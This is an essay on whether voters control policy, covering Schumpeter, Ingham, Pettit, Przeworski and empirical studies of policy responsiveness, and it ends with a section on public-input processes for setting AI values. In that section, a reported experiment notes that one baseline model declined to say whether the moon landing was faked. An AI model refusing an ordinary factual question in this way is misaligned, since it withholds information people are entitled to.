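Elections might give voters control over policy as well as over who governs, because politicians who fear losing the next election have a reason to do what voters want. But Schumpeter wrote that democracy "does not and cannot mean that the people actually rule", because most citizens have no definite opinion on most issues and politicians manufacture many of the opinions they do have. In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Ingham accepts this low view of voters for the sake of argument but denies that Schumpeter's conclusion follows.

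### A ruler with no opinion on interest rates

Schumpeter never set out his reasoning in steps, so Ingham reconstructs it. The people control a policy only if they have a collective will about it, and they have a collective will only if each citizen has a view. The typical citizen has no view on most issues, so the people do not control most policies.

Ingham argues that control does not require a will. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank at any time. The banker wants to keep his job, so he sets whatever interest rate he thinks the autocrat wants. If the autocrat knows nothing about monetary policy and has no opinion on the rate, the banker decides for himself. But the banker would set the rate at 3 percent if the autocrat came to want that, so the autocrat still controls interest rates. Ingham borrows Pettit's comparison to a rider who lets a horse go where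 it likes but can turn it at any moment.

By Ingham's definition, the people control policy in some area if, for any policy in that area, the government would enact it if the people collectively wanted it. They can have this power without using it. Similarly, a billionaire who buys a newspaper and leaves the editors alone still controls its coverage, and others have reason to worry because he may not stay indifferent.

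The definition applies only to those who can form a will. Ingham points out that an autocrat in a coma controls nothing, even though his officials would obey him if he were awake. Schumpeter never claimed that ordinary citizens were incapable of forming opinions. Ingham treats the will of the majority as the people's will, and he leaves the problem of majority cycles to his other work.

The comparison with an autocrat overstates voters' control, however. An autocrat can dismiss the banker at any time and over interest rates alone, while voters get one chance every few years and have to judge a government on everything at once. Suppose that 60 percent of voters want lower interest rates, but most of them care more about immigration and vote on that. A government could safely ignore their view on rates. An autocrat also decides alone, while millions of citizens need someone to raise an issue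 and organize them around it.

Ingham admits that the threat of losing office may not work in practice. His argument is about what control means, and it shows that people can be indifferent to a policy and still control it. Whether voters in a particular country control policy depends on how their politicians would respond if a majority formed a view.

### Influencing opinion and controlling it

Schumpeter's other argument is that if elites can manufacture the people's will, the elites seem to be in control. Ingham responds by imagining another autocrat, who wants to keep unemployment down and asks an adviser how a policy would affect it. The autocrat believes whatever the adviser tells him, so the adviser can trick him into choosing a bad policy. But the government still does what the autocrat chooses, which is why the adviser bothers to mislead him.

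The autocrat does lose control over unemployment. Ingham compares him to an investor who knows nothing about finance and relies on a self-serving adviser. The investor controls what is in his portfolio, but because of the bad advice he doesn't control when he can retire. This is a large concession, because most people care less about policies than about the jobs and prices those policies affect.

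If the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy at all, the adviser would control policy through him. Aristotle thought demagogues could dominate a democracy this way, because they had power over the opinions of the people, who had power over everything. Ingham therefore says that the people rule only if they control policy and nobody else controls what they want.

Controlling opinion is much harder than influencing it. Elites would control public opinion only if they could make the public want whatever they chose. The evidence that opinions follow leaders shows influence, and Ingham thinks people's reason for following leaders may limit how far leaders can move them. Conservative voters who hear that their party supports a bill may sensibly infer that the bill is conservative. In an experiment by John Bullock, Republicans became more favorable to expanding Medicaid, an American public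 health insurance program, after reading a made-up claim that their party supported it. But if the party called for a massive expansion of welfare, its voters might decide that it was no longer conservative and stop taking its advice.

Republican activists' sudden support for Nixon's wage and price controls suggests that leaders can go quite far before this happens. Ingham allows for occasional such manipulation, but nobody knows how often a party could get away with it.

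### When elites agree or dominate the media

Ingham argues that even if party leaders controlled their own followers, rival parties would pull opinion in different directions, and no leader would control the opinion of the whole country. This argument is harder to defend when all the main parties agree, but he replies that competition should break up the agreement. If a policy has no popular support of its own, one of the parties can win votes by opposing it, and if none does, a new party can. He compares politicians to producers in a competitive market, who cannot control the price of their product even though they would all like it to be higher.

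Ingham calls this a plausible conjecture. He adds that if parties ignore such opportunities and newcomers cannot take advantage of them, the system is not genuinely competitive. This protects his claim but leaves open how many real democracies are competitive enough. Elites can also agree for long enough to do harm, as the early growth in support for the Vietnam War among moderately informed American liberals suggests.

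If one side dominates the media, a rival party may be eager to object but unable to reach voters. Orbán's allies controlled much of Hungary's media for years, and after returning to power in 2010 he won three more elections. His defeat in 2026 shows that his side did not completely control public opinion. It may still have controlled opinion on subjects that voters could not check against their own experience, such as a foreign country's plans.

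Balanced news coverage would not prove that elites lack control either. By Ingham's own reasoning, media owners who could turn the public against any policy would control public opinion even if they never used that power, just as the indifferent autocrat controls interest rates.

### Does policy follow opinion?

Ingham shows that popular control is possible, but we can learn whether it exists only from evidence about what governments do. The best-known study, Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), found little sign of it in the United States. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among affluent people, who had higher incomes than 90 percent of Americans. They also compared the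 number of powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

| Whose preferences | Effect when considered alone | Effect when considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A higher number means that support for a change better predicted whether it happened, and zero means that support didn't predict it at all. The opinions of middle-income citizens predict policy fairly well when considered alone, but their effect almost disappears once the model also includes affluent citizens and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" and often get what they want only because affluent people want it too.

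The influence of two groups is hard to separate when they nearly always agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that most rich people and most middle-income people were on the same side in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases, or 89.6 percent. In the other 185 cases, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich did better at getting new policies adopted, as the government made 37 percent of the changes that only the rich favored, compared with 26 percent of those that only the middle favored. The rich did not always push policy to the right. For example, one of their victories was wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

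Bashir (2015) tested Gilens and Page's statistical method on artificial data, for which he knew the right answer. When he gave middle-income citizens slightly more than half as much influence as affluent ones, the method still estimated their influence as essentially zero in more than 20 percent of trials. The figure of 0.03 is therefore not strong evidence that their true influence is close to zero.

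Enns points out in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that two groups can support policies to different degrees and still rank them in the same order. In his example, 72 percent of middle-income people want more money for schools and 52 percent want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 percent of the rich. A government that acted on the more popular proposal would choose schools whichever group it followed. Enns finds that American policy is about where it would be if the government followed the middle class and ignored the rich.

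These replies refute the claim that middle-income Americans usually lose when they disagree with the rich, but they do not show that middle-income Americans control policy, because people can get the policies they want without controlling them. The dispute about influence also continues. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, describe a 2020 study in which Bowman tried many versions of the analysis and again found that the preferences of the wealthy had an effect that those of other groups did not.

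Persson and Sundell studied about 3,000 policy proposals in thirty European countries and found that the rich had a small advantage there too. This advantage was not systematically related to economic inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership or voter turnout. In *Poor choices?* (2025), Lindqvist, Persson and colleagues compared individual Europeans' opinions with what their governments did. People in the top tenth of incomes got the outcome they wanted 57.5 percent of the time, and people in the bottom tenth 52.2 percent. Random decisions would have given each group the outcome it wanted about 50 percent of the time.

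Low figures are partly unavoidable because people disagree. If a country is split 55 to 45 on every issue, a government that always follows the majority satisfies people only 55 percent of the time on average. But Lindqvist and colleagues also found that having one's preferred party in government raised the figure by less than one percentage point. Richer people were more likely to vote and to see their preferred party in power, but this did not explain their advantage. Choosing the government may therefore give people less control over particular policies than Ingham's banker example suggests.

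None of these studies directly tests popular control as Ingham defines it. They compare policy with survey answers, and many respondents have no settled view. A government could ignore weak opinions and still give way to a majority that cared. The closest evidence comes from changes that had broad support within an income group. Bashir found that when at least 80 percent of middle-income Americans favored a change, the government made it within four years only 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when the same share of affluent Americans favored one. If control means that the government would enact whatever a group wanted, neither group fully had it. However, even 80 percent support does not show that people cared enough to change their votes.

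### Control through challenge

Pettit agrees with Schumpeter that elections cannot carry out a common will. In *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter*, he describes people's preferences as "too messy and too manipulable" for that. But he argues that people can also control their rulers through constitutional limits and contestation, or publicly challenging what the government does. He hopes these controls can make a government follow the community's standards, even if there is no single policy the community wants.

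Suppose a minister decides to build a highway through a village. The residents have too few votes to threaten the government, and the rest of the country has no opinion. The residents can still go to court, complain to an inspectorate or take their case to the press. The minister then has to defend the route by standards that most of the country accepts, such as fair compensation. If he cannot, he may have to change the route. None of this requires the country to have a collective will about the highway.

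In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) argues that democracy should have both an electoral and a contestatory side. He points out that few people would call a country democratic if it had faultless elections but no viable opposition or independent courts. Pettit (2024) urges people not to privilege elections over the many other ways citizens control government. He wants impartial officials with specialized jobs to be appointed, because needing votes could give them motives that conflict with their work. He values elections partly because they commit everyone to the freedoms people need to challenge a government.

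Pettit also distinguishes influence from control. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains the distinction with a man who stands in the road waving his arms. He influences the traffic, because drivers slow down or swerve, but he cannot direct it unless they accept his authority, as they would a police officer's. Similarly, protesters may alarm a minister without moving policy in the direction they want.

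Contestation may also give more control to some citizens than to others. Gilens and Page found almost no correlation between the positions of interest groups and the preferences of average citizens (0.04), and a slightly negative one for business groups (−0.10). Their data cover lobbying groups rather than courts or inspectorates, but lawsuits and public campaigns also take money and organization. Pettit could reply that challengers needn't represent the majority if they must appeal to standards that everyone shares. But the results would then depend heavily on the judges and officials who apply those standards.

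Schumpeter also wanted independent courts and agencies, but he valued them for keeping many decisions out of politics, while Pettit sees them as part of the people's control. They disagree more sharply about what citizens should do between elections. Pettit wants citizens to contest decisions, which they could hardly do if they followed Schumpeter's advice to leave politicians alone.

### What a defender of Schumpeter can still say

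A defender of Schumpeter has to give up the argument that people cannot rule because they are ignorant and easily influenced, but can still say that Ingham's kind of control is too weak to count as ruling, since people may never use it, or may use it only as their leaders suggest. Ingham replies that advertisers influence how people spend their money, yet nobody would think it unimportant if people lost the power to decide how to spend it. This is a good reason to value popular control, but it does not settle whether people who have it are ruling.

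The defender can also argue that popular control is a poor test of democracy. Ingham thinks popular control may be necessary for democracy, but applying this test requires knowing what a government would do if the majority held a different opinion. Observers can more easily find out whether rivals may compete for votes and whether losers leave office. A minimalist can therefore leave popular control out of the definition and treat it as something that elections may produce to varying degrees.

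Minimalists can accept some of Pettit's institutions as part of democracy, because elections are not free without a viable opposition and courts that protect political rights. But if a judge stops the highway that most voters want, a minimalist has no reason to call the ruling an act of popular control, even if the judge is right to protect the villagers.

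## Is the power to remove rulers enough?

Schumpeter asked his readers to imagine a country that, in a democratic way, persecutes Christians, burns witches and slaughters Jews. Nobody would approve of these practices just because the country had followed the correct procedure. He then asked whether his readers would still prefer its constitution to an undemocratic one that avoided such crimes. He argued that anyone who answers no holds some ideals above democracy.

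The thought experiment appears just before Schumpeter's attack on the classical doctrine, in a chapter about whether socialists were sincere democrats. He thought that socialist parties supported democracy when it served their ideals and interests "and not otherwise". He did not consider them unusual in this, since a reader who would give up democracy to stop the burning of witches treats it the same way as a socialist who would give it up to end capitalism.

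### A democracy that burns witches

Schumpeter expected most readers to recognize John Calvin's Geneva and colonial Massachusetts as democracies, even though Geneva burned heretics and Massachusetts persecuted religious dissenters. He also gave examples of rulers protecting victims from the public. He thought that witch hunting grew out of popular feeling and that absolute monarchs eventually suppressed it. In his account, medieval Jews owed their survival to popes and princes, although the princes were also protecting a source of revenue.

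Some of this evidence is weak. He inferred that the Roman public approved of persecuting Christians partly from the biographer Suetonius, who listed Nero's persecution among the emperor's creditable acts. That is better evidence of Suetonius's own view than of the public's. But the experiment requires only one persecution that most people wanted, and there have surely been many.

Schumpeter concluded that democracy is a method of reaching decisions, so it cannot be an end in itself regardless of what people decide. He also argued that it is not a sure means to freedom or justice, because no method produces the same results everywhere. A reasonable person's loyalty to democracy therefore depends on their ideals and on how well democracy serves those ideals in a particular society.

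The experiment doesn't prove quite this much. Someone who would break a promise to save a life may still value keeping promises for its own sake, and someone who would give up elections to prevent a massacre may still value elections for more than their results. Schumpeter showed that democracy is not the highest value, but it could still be one value among several. He granted that a person could logically treat a method as an ultimate value, but he thought it more natural to call a people that chose a massacre a rabble and to fight it.

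Schumpeter also made his readers' choice unusually easy by stipulating that the undemocratic constitution would avoid the persecution. In practice, people who suspend elections to protect a minority cannot be sure that the next ruler will protect it too. Earlier in the chapter, he gave a similar warning about socialists who wanted to set democracy aside during the transition to socialism, writing that such provisional arrangements might last for a century or more. Someone who doesn't value elections for their own sake could therefore still have good reason to keep them despite some very bad decisions.

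### What loyalty to elections rests on

If Schumpeter is right, people's loyalty to democracy is weakest when they most need it. A party that loses a dispute over a minor tax will probably wait for the next election, but a party that loses one over what it considers a matter of good and evil may decide that elections no longer serve its ideals.

In 1999 Przeworski also defended elections by their results, but he chose one that people with very different ideals can all want, which is that elections prevent killing. In his view, this would make elections worth defending even if they never brought more justice or equality. However, this defense is about killing between rivals for power. In Schumpeter's imaginary country, two parties could take turns in office for a century without a coup while both burned witches. Przeworski acknowledged that voting authorizes governments to jail people and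 sometimes to take their lives.

The argument from peace also gives little reason to prefer elections to a dictatorship that keeps order. Przeworski described to Kempf an imaginary Miss Zhou in Guangdong, China, who stays out of politics and is satisfied with her life as her income grows. He and his former students had found that economies grow about as fast under dictatorship as under democracy. A defender of elections has to explain what Miss Zhou is missing if she is safe and increasingly prosperous.

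Przeworski's answer by 2024 was that the value of democracy is "intrinsic" and lies in the capacity of citizens, as a collectivity, to choose their governments. Miss Zhou lacks this capacity even if she never wishes for it. But he gave little argument for the claim. When Kempf asked why democracy matters if people can be happy without it, Przeworski said there was something deep about freedom, and added, "I can't tell what it is." He had lived in communist Poland, where elections decided nothing, so he knew from experience what it was like to lack that choice. He also told Gultasli that voters in Brazil, Poland and Hungary had shown how strongly people value the power to choose who governs them. The voters may have shown this, but they also had ordinary reasons to want a new government.

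Besides peace, another practical reason for elections in the 2024 essay is precaution. Voters who let a competent government entrench itself may enjoy good policies for a while, but they cannot remove it if it later becomes incompetent or cruel. This is a good reply to anyone who finds Schumpeter's benevolent autocrat appealing.

Algeria shows how these defenses can lead to different conclusions. In 1992 its rulers called off the second round of its first multiparty parliamentary elections since independence, because Islamists seemed likely to win. A civil war followed. On Schumpeter's view, people could reasonably support the cancellation if they expected an Islamist government to destroy something they valued more than democracy. Someone who values elections for preventing bloodshed has a strong reason to condemn it in hindsight, although nobody knows what the Islamists would have done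 in office. Someone who values the power to choose governments has to weigh the immediate loss of that power against the possibility that the winners would have taken it away later. Przeworski asks who is entitled to decide that a people is voting to end its own democracy, but he doesn't answer the question.

Przeworski's 2024 view is still minimalist as a definition, because it explains why choosing governments is worth having without adding to what a country must do to count as a democracy. But it is hard to say who has this capacity to choose governments. In the same essay, Przeworski denies that "the people" exists in the singular, and a single voter almost never decides an election. In *Freedom to choose and democracy* (2003), he called the ability to take part in collective decisions "a paltry notion of freedom", and argued that democracy is impoverished when many people cannot vote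 for what they most want.

The two statements are compatible if the power to choose a government has some value in any free election and more value when the parties offer real alternatives. In *Freedom to Choose and Democracy*, Harding (2011) used surveys from many countries to test whether people value such alternatives, and found that satisfaction with democracy depended most on the substance of the choices voters had. But voters may be satisfied because some party shares their views, not because they value choosing for its own sake.

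### Equal liberty

In *Procedural Democracy, the Bulwark of Equal Liberty* (2013), the political theorists Maria Paula Saffon and Nadia Urbinati argue that democratic procedures are valuable because they respect people's equal political liberty. On this view, the power to choose governments matters even to a citizen whose vote changes nothing, because that citizen still has the same share as everyone else in deciding who makes the laws. Those who lose an election have to obey laws they dislike, but nobody has treated them as inferiors.

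A defense of democracy based only on peace leaves out citizens' part in choosing who governs. Przeworski's coin toss can give two parties an equal chance of governing without giving citizens any say. Many people would feel they had lost something if a coin replaced their elections, even if the country stayed just as peaceful.

Unequal votes are a harder test. John Stuart Mill thought that everyone should have a voice but that the opinions of wiser and more virtuous people should count for more. Suppose that graduates had two votes each and everyone else had one. Parties could still compete freely and voters could still remove governments. A minimalist who cares only about peaceful competition would have no objection in principle, but someone who values equal liberty would object.

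A minimalist can accept equal liberty as the reason for valuing elections without requiring them to produce any particular policy, since Saffon and Urbinati also defend a procedure. But the minimalist then has to treat equal votes as part of democracy, and can no longer treat every kind of equality as a value that citizens may hold or reject. This seems worth conceding, because without some idea of equality it is hard to explain why the power to choose a government should belong to all citizens and not just the best educated.

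### Does minimalism excuse apathy?

Critics in the 1960s complained that minimalists had stopped asking what politics does for citizens. According to *Antielitism Revisited*, the political scientist Peter Bachrach launched the label "democratic elitism" with a 1967 book. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog reports that he saw distrust of the "common man" as the core of the theory. Bachrach wanted citizens to take part in decisions because it would develop their abilities.

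Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, argued that such theorists had turned a radical ideal into a conservative one. Mill had judged governments by whether they improved the virtue and intelligence of their people, but the newer writers cared more about stability and efficiency. Walker quoted the political scientist Lester Milbrath, who wanted to keep urging citizens to be active without wanting or expecting most of them to become so. He thought the urging sustained a belief in everyone's right to take part, and that this belief influenced how political leaders behaved.

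Walker had named Dahl among the elitists. Dahl (1966) replied in *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"* that Walker had mistaken descriptions for recommendations. Someone can find that few citizens take part, and study how democracy survives anyway, without approving of it. Dahl called American rates of participation "deplorably low". But he did not think more participation was always better, since turnout had risen in the last years of the Weimar Republic without improving its democracy. He thought citizens needed roughly equal opportunities to act, in practice as well as in law, and that these depended partly on income, wealth and education.

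Dahl was right that describing apathy is different from praising it, but some of his colleagues did find good in apathy. Bernard Berelson and his coauthors wrote, in a passage Dahl quoted, that some people's lack of interest "is not without its benefits", because a country full of partisans might become fanatical. Schumpeter went further and told voters to leave politicians alone between elections.

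In a conversation with Smith, Pateman recalled that people were taking part in politics everywhere in the 1960s, while academic theorists regarded participation as dangerous. In her 1970 book, she asked why apathy was most common among people of low income and status. She argued that if most people were uninterested by nature, apathy would be about equally common in every class. She thought that institutions taught people to be passive. Someone who spends every working day following orders gets little practice in making joint decisions and little reason to feel capable of influencing them. She concluded that people learn to participate by participating, and she wanted workers to share in running their firms.

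Her evidence supported the link between taking part and feeling capable, but she admitted that researchers knew too little about firms in which workers helped make decisions at every level. She also accepted that a theory of competing leaders could accommodate her point about education. A minimalist can agree that participation makes better citizens, and support workplace democracy for that reason, while denying that a country must have it to be democratic.

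Pateman's harder challenge is that a firm is a political system too, because managers have power over people who cannot vote them out. If choosing one's rulers is valuable in itself, a minimalist has to explain why this is not true at work. One answer is that a worker can usually change jobs more easily than a citizen can change countries, but this difference is much smaller in a town with one large employer. Przeworski's 2024 argument therefore gives him some reason to want democracy in firms, even though his definition covers only governments.

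### Great wealth and equal votes

Both supporters and opponents of universal suffrage long expected it to make incomes more equal, because most voters should gain from some redistribution. Suppose that five citizens have incomes of 20, 20, 30, 50 and 130. A 20 percent tax raises 50, which gives each citizen 10 if it is shared equally. The three poorest pay 6 or less and get back 10, so a majority gains. The same should be true whenever the average income is higher than the median, as it usually is.

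Yet Przeworski told Kempf that his biggest disappointment with democracy was that inequality is about the same in democracies and other regimes. In his 2024 essay he wrote about New York, where about a hundred thousand schoolchildren had no permanent home and where he once overheard a rich person say that he owned fourteen houses. Przeworski thought such inequality would be impossible if representative institutions worked well. He admitted to Kempf that he did not know why they had failed, though he had always suspected the influence of money.

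Some critics think this concession should have changed his theory. *Democratic Elitism* (2025) argues that the Italian theorists Vilfredo Pareto, Gaetano Mosca and Robert Michels wanted to contain the rule of the wealthy, partly by separating the idea of democracy from elections. In this account, Przeworski and other later writers turned their warnings into celebrations of electoral competition. "Celebration" does not fit Przeworski's view of elections in New York well, but the book raises a fair worry. If money largely determines who can run and what they can propose, poor voters may be able to choose only among candidates acceptable to the rich.

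Przeworski cares about equality but keeps it out of his definition because other people care more about liberty, and people need elections to settle that disagreement. This is a good reply to the claim that a country must have equal incomes to be a democracy, but it does not answer the complaint that unequal wealth makes the elections themselves unfree. If one family owns every television station and no challenger can reach the voters, the country has a defective election as well as an unfair distribution of property. Przeworski accepts that people may have a formal right to take part in politics but lack the material means to use it, and he cites Mill's view that democracy needs high wages and universal reading.

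### How much does a free election need?

When Kempf suggested that Przeworski would not go as far as reducing democracy to free and fair elections, Przeworski answered, "Oh, I do go that far." But he added that such elections have many preconditions, which critics think makes the definition unstable. If it includes free speech, free association, independent courts and neutral officials, and perhaps even schools and decent wages, it begins to resemble the long lists that minimalists wanted to avoid.

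Przeworski replies that citizens need these things to choose a government, so they are not extra goals of democracy. The distinction affects how much of each freedom a minimalist must demand. Voters need to be free to criticize ministers, read about the budget and hold rallies. They do not need erotic novels to judge a government, so banning such novels may be oppressive without being undemocratic. A maximalist who includes personal liberty in democracy would call the ban undemocratic. Similarly, minimalists need courts to stop a government from disqualifying its opponents, but not to strike down unfair inheritance laws.

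The distinction is less helpful when a precondition comes in degrees. People who cannot read can recognize a party's symbol on a ballot, but they will struggle to check what the party says. More schooling helps, but no particular amount marks the point at which their choice becomes free. Money raises the same problem. A party that can spend a hundred times as much as its rival has an overwhelming advantage, but it is less clear how to judge one that can spend twice as much. Someone who believes choices are free only among people with nearly equal resources could use the preconditions to justify a complete program of economic equality.

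A minimalist can set a limit on the preconditions for democracy by asking whether the opposition could still win if enough voters turned against the government. It usually could if the government had twice as much money, but it might not if the government had a monopoly of television. This test does not require everyone to have equal influence. Observers will disagree about how to apply it, but their disagreement will be about whether voters can remove their rulers. Minimalism can therefore include many preconditions without becoming a theory of the good society.

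### A popular law against a minority

Suppose 80 percent of voters support a law that closes a religious minority's places of worship and bars its members from teaching in public schools. Members of the minority can still vote, publish newspapers, form parties and campaign for repeal. The law is democratic on Przeworski's conception, but a minimalist can call it unjust and ask the courts to strike it down as unconstitutional. The French immigration law that Przeworski found repulsive is a less clear case, because it restricted the rights of noncitizens, who could not vote against those who passed it.

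Przeworski reassures losers that defeats are always temporary as long as democracy survives. Americans dismayed by George W. Bush's victories in 2000 and 2004 saw Barack Obama win in 2008. A religious minority that has lost rights under a law may have to wait much longer. If it makes up 10 percent of the electorate and two large parties have 46 and 44 percent, its votes can decide who governs, so either party might offer to repeal the law. But if most other voters care strongly about keeping the law, a party that made this offer would lose more votes than it gained. The minority could then take part in fair elections for generations without getting its rights back.

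Small changes to the law would change the minimalist's verdict. If the government also banned the minority's newspapers or its party, the elections would no longer be free. The same might be true if members had held their political meetings in the places of worship, or if the teachers who lost their jobs became too poor or frightened to campaign. Minimalism therefore supports many minority rights, but only because free elections depend on them. That reason leaves out much of the harm, since closing a place of worship wrongs the people who pray there even if none of them ever discussed politics there.

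Schumpeter's imaginary country is an extreme version of the same case. A government that burns some of its voters and terrifies the rest can hardly be holding free elections, unless the victims never had the vote. But people object to burning witches mainly for reasons unrelated to elections. To explain what is wrong with persecution, a minimalist needs moral beliefs that are not about how people choose governments. Minimalists can hold such beliefs, and their definition does not imply that victims must obey every law a fairly elected government passes.

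## Is there a popular will for AI to follow?

Developers of AI systems also have to choose which moral beliefs their systems will act on, and some have asked the public for help. Making a system act on intended goals and values is called alignment. A chatbot's maker has to decide, for example, whether the chatbot should give an opinion about abortion when a user asks, and the decision affects what millions of people read. When Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, announced its *Collective Constitutional AI* experiment, it wrote that a small number of developers mostly set these values, with "little opportunity for the public to weigh in". Its rival OpenAI, in *Collective alignment* (2025), wrote that "no single person or institution" should define ideal behavior for everyone.

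Some researchers want to find a public will. The subtitle of *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a proposal for aligning language models, begins "Integrating Public Will with Expert Intelligence". A developer can consult people without believing in a public will, but can follow one only if it exists. Schumpeter and Riker wrote about governments, so applying their objections to AI companies extends their arguments to a case they never considered.

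### Rules from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly by a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and the model learns to prefer responses that fit them. In 2023 the company and a research group, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public supply the principles. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the research group called public input "crucial" because AI would change how people work and communicate.

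For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that the training method could not satisfy, leaving 275 statements. They turned those with the widest agreement into 75 principles.

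Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the public's principles beside the 58 that the company wrote. About half of the ideas overlap. The public's list puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what an AI should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer.

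Another test compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys. The public's model matched Americans' opinions two to three percentage points less well than the other model, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to take sides. Doing what people want from an AI is therefore different from copying their opinions. For example, someone with strong views on abortion may still want a chatbot to stay neutral on it.

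The experiment did not measure how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that earlier research had not investigated this for any model trained on a constitution.

### What OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI's work on public input now centers on its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The company published a first draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* in May 2024 and invited comments for two weeks. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a news report from the time, noted that OpenAI had not said whether or how it would use them. The company later ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which it mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August 2025 it reported a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

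In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which other developers and users direct the models. The company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach and describes it as helping people pursue what matters to them. A model can do that for each user without knowing what the public as a whole wants.

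OpenAI has adopted some of the public's advice but kept the decision for itself. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it describes public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. The company is free to reject that feedback, so "control" overstates the public's influence. Proposals to hand decisions to a wider community have made little progress. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) found that decentralized governance had "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community".

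### Did participants have views before anyone asked?

Schumpeter doubted that most citizens have definite wishes about national policy, and people have had even less time to form wishes about chatbots. When Huang and colleagues ran pilots without example statements, participants were often confused and made suggestions unrelated to the task. The researchers also had trouble with low-quality answers, so they admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends.

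The screening probably improved the answers, but it also changed whom the sample represented. About 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, and presumably fewer had both read about and discussed such systems. The researchers assumed that the screening would not bias the results much, but people who already followed AI may have been more enthusiastic or more worried about it than other Americans.

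The experiment asked people only once, so nobody knows whether they would have voted the same way a year later. Some of the principles probably express settled views, since people who have never used a chatbot still object to lying and bullying and can apply those beliefs to one. It is less likely that many participants had a considered view on another of the 75 principles, that a chatbot should choose the response that is "more convenient".

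### Who wrote the options and set the threshold?

The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. At least nine of the 21 reappear among the final principles, in similar words or merged with other statements. Huang and colleagues think these statements made little difference because participants added so many others. They may be right, since a rule against endorsing torture would have been popular whoever proposed it. But participants had less chance to consider ideas that neither the researchers nor an early voter suggested.

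The counting rule also affected the result. Software divided participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares, to keep the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. They ranked the statements by this score and took statements from the top until they had 95 separate ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723.

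Two invented rules show how the method can differ from an ordinary count:

| Invented rule | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be funny | 98% | 70% | about 88% | 0.69 | Left out |
| The AI should be brief | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |

More people want the AI to be funny than brief, but only the rule about brevity is adopted. Both ways of counting are reasonable, since a simple count treats every person alike and the researchers' score gives the smaller group more protection. Riker's complaint that results depend on the voting rule therefore applies here, even without a cycle.

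The public had even less say in the cutoff. The researchers matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution so that they could compare the two models fairly, and acknowledged that there was no "true" reference point. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cutoff, so a slightly longer list would have included more of the public's ideas.

A less careful company could use the same steps as Anthropic to get the constitution it wanted, producing what Schumpeter called a manufactured will. Accusing Anthropic of this would be unfair, because the researchers published their data and explained their choices.

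### Agreement until something has to give

Two of the researchers' starting statements directly addressed Schumpeter's subject. One said an AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other said it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement across the two groups. Yet the final constitution includes a principle that the AI should choose the response that "most encourages the common good between humans". Participants could agree on the common good when the statement didn't mention giving something up for it.

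Schumpeter observed that people who all want health may still disagree about vaccination. The public's principles for AI leave similar disagreements open. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get into her violent husband's phone to find evidence of his threats. Under those principles, the chatbot should be as helpful and law-abiding as possible and invade privacy as little as possible. Participants approved each principle separately but did not vote on which should prevail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

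*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, reports the same difficulty with a newer method, in which AI agents represent citizens. Each agent interviews a person about a policy and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts the result. In early tests, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents. They reached agreement at the first opportunity in all 1,000 discussions because the simulated people were easily satisfied with general statements. To get real disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, including limiting government surveillance and giving people ownership of their data.

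In nearly 6,000 budget discussions, again with simulated people, a person had more influence on the result if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its demands in numbers or spoke later. The choice of AI model also made a difference. If citizens used such agents, those who knew how to instruct them, or could afford a better one, might get more of what they wanted.

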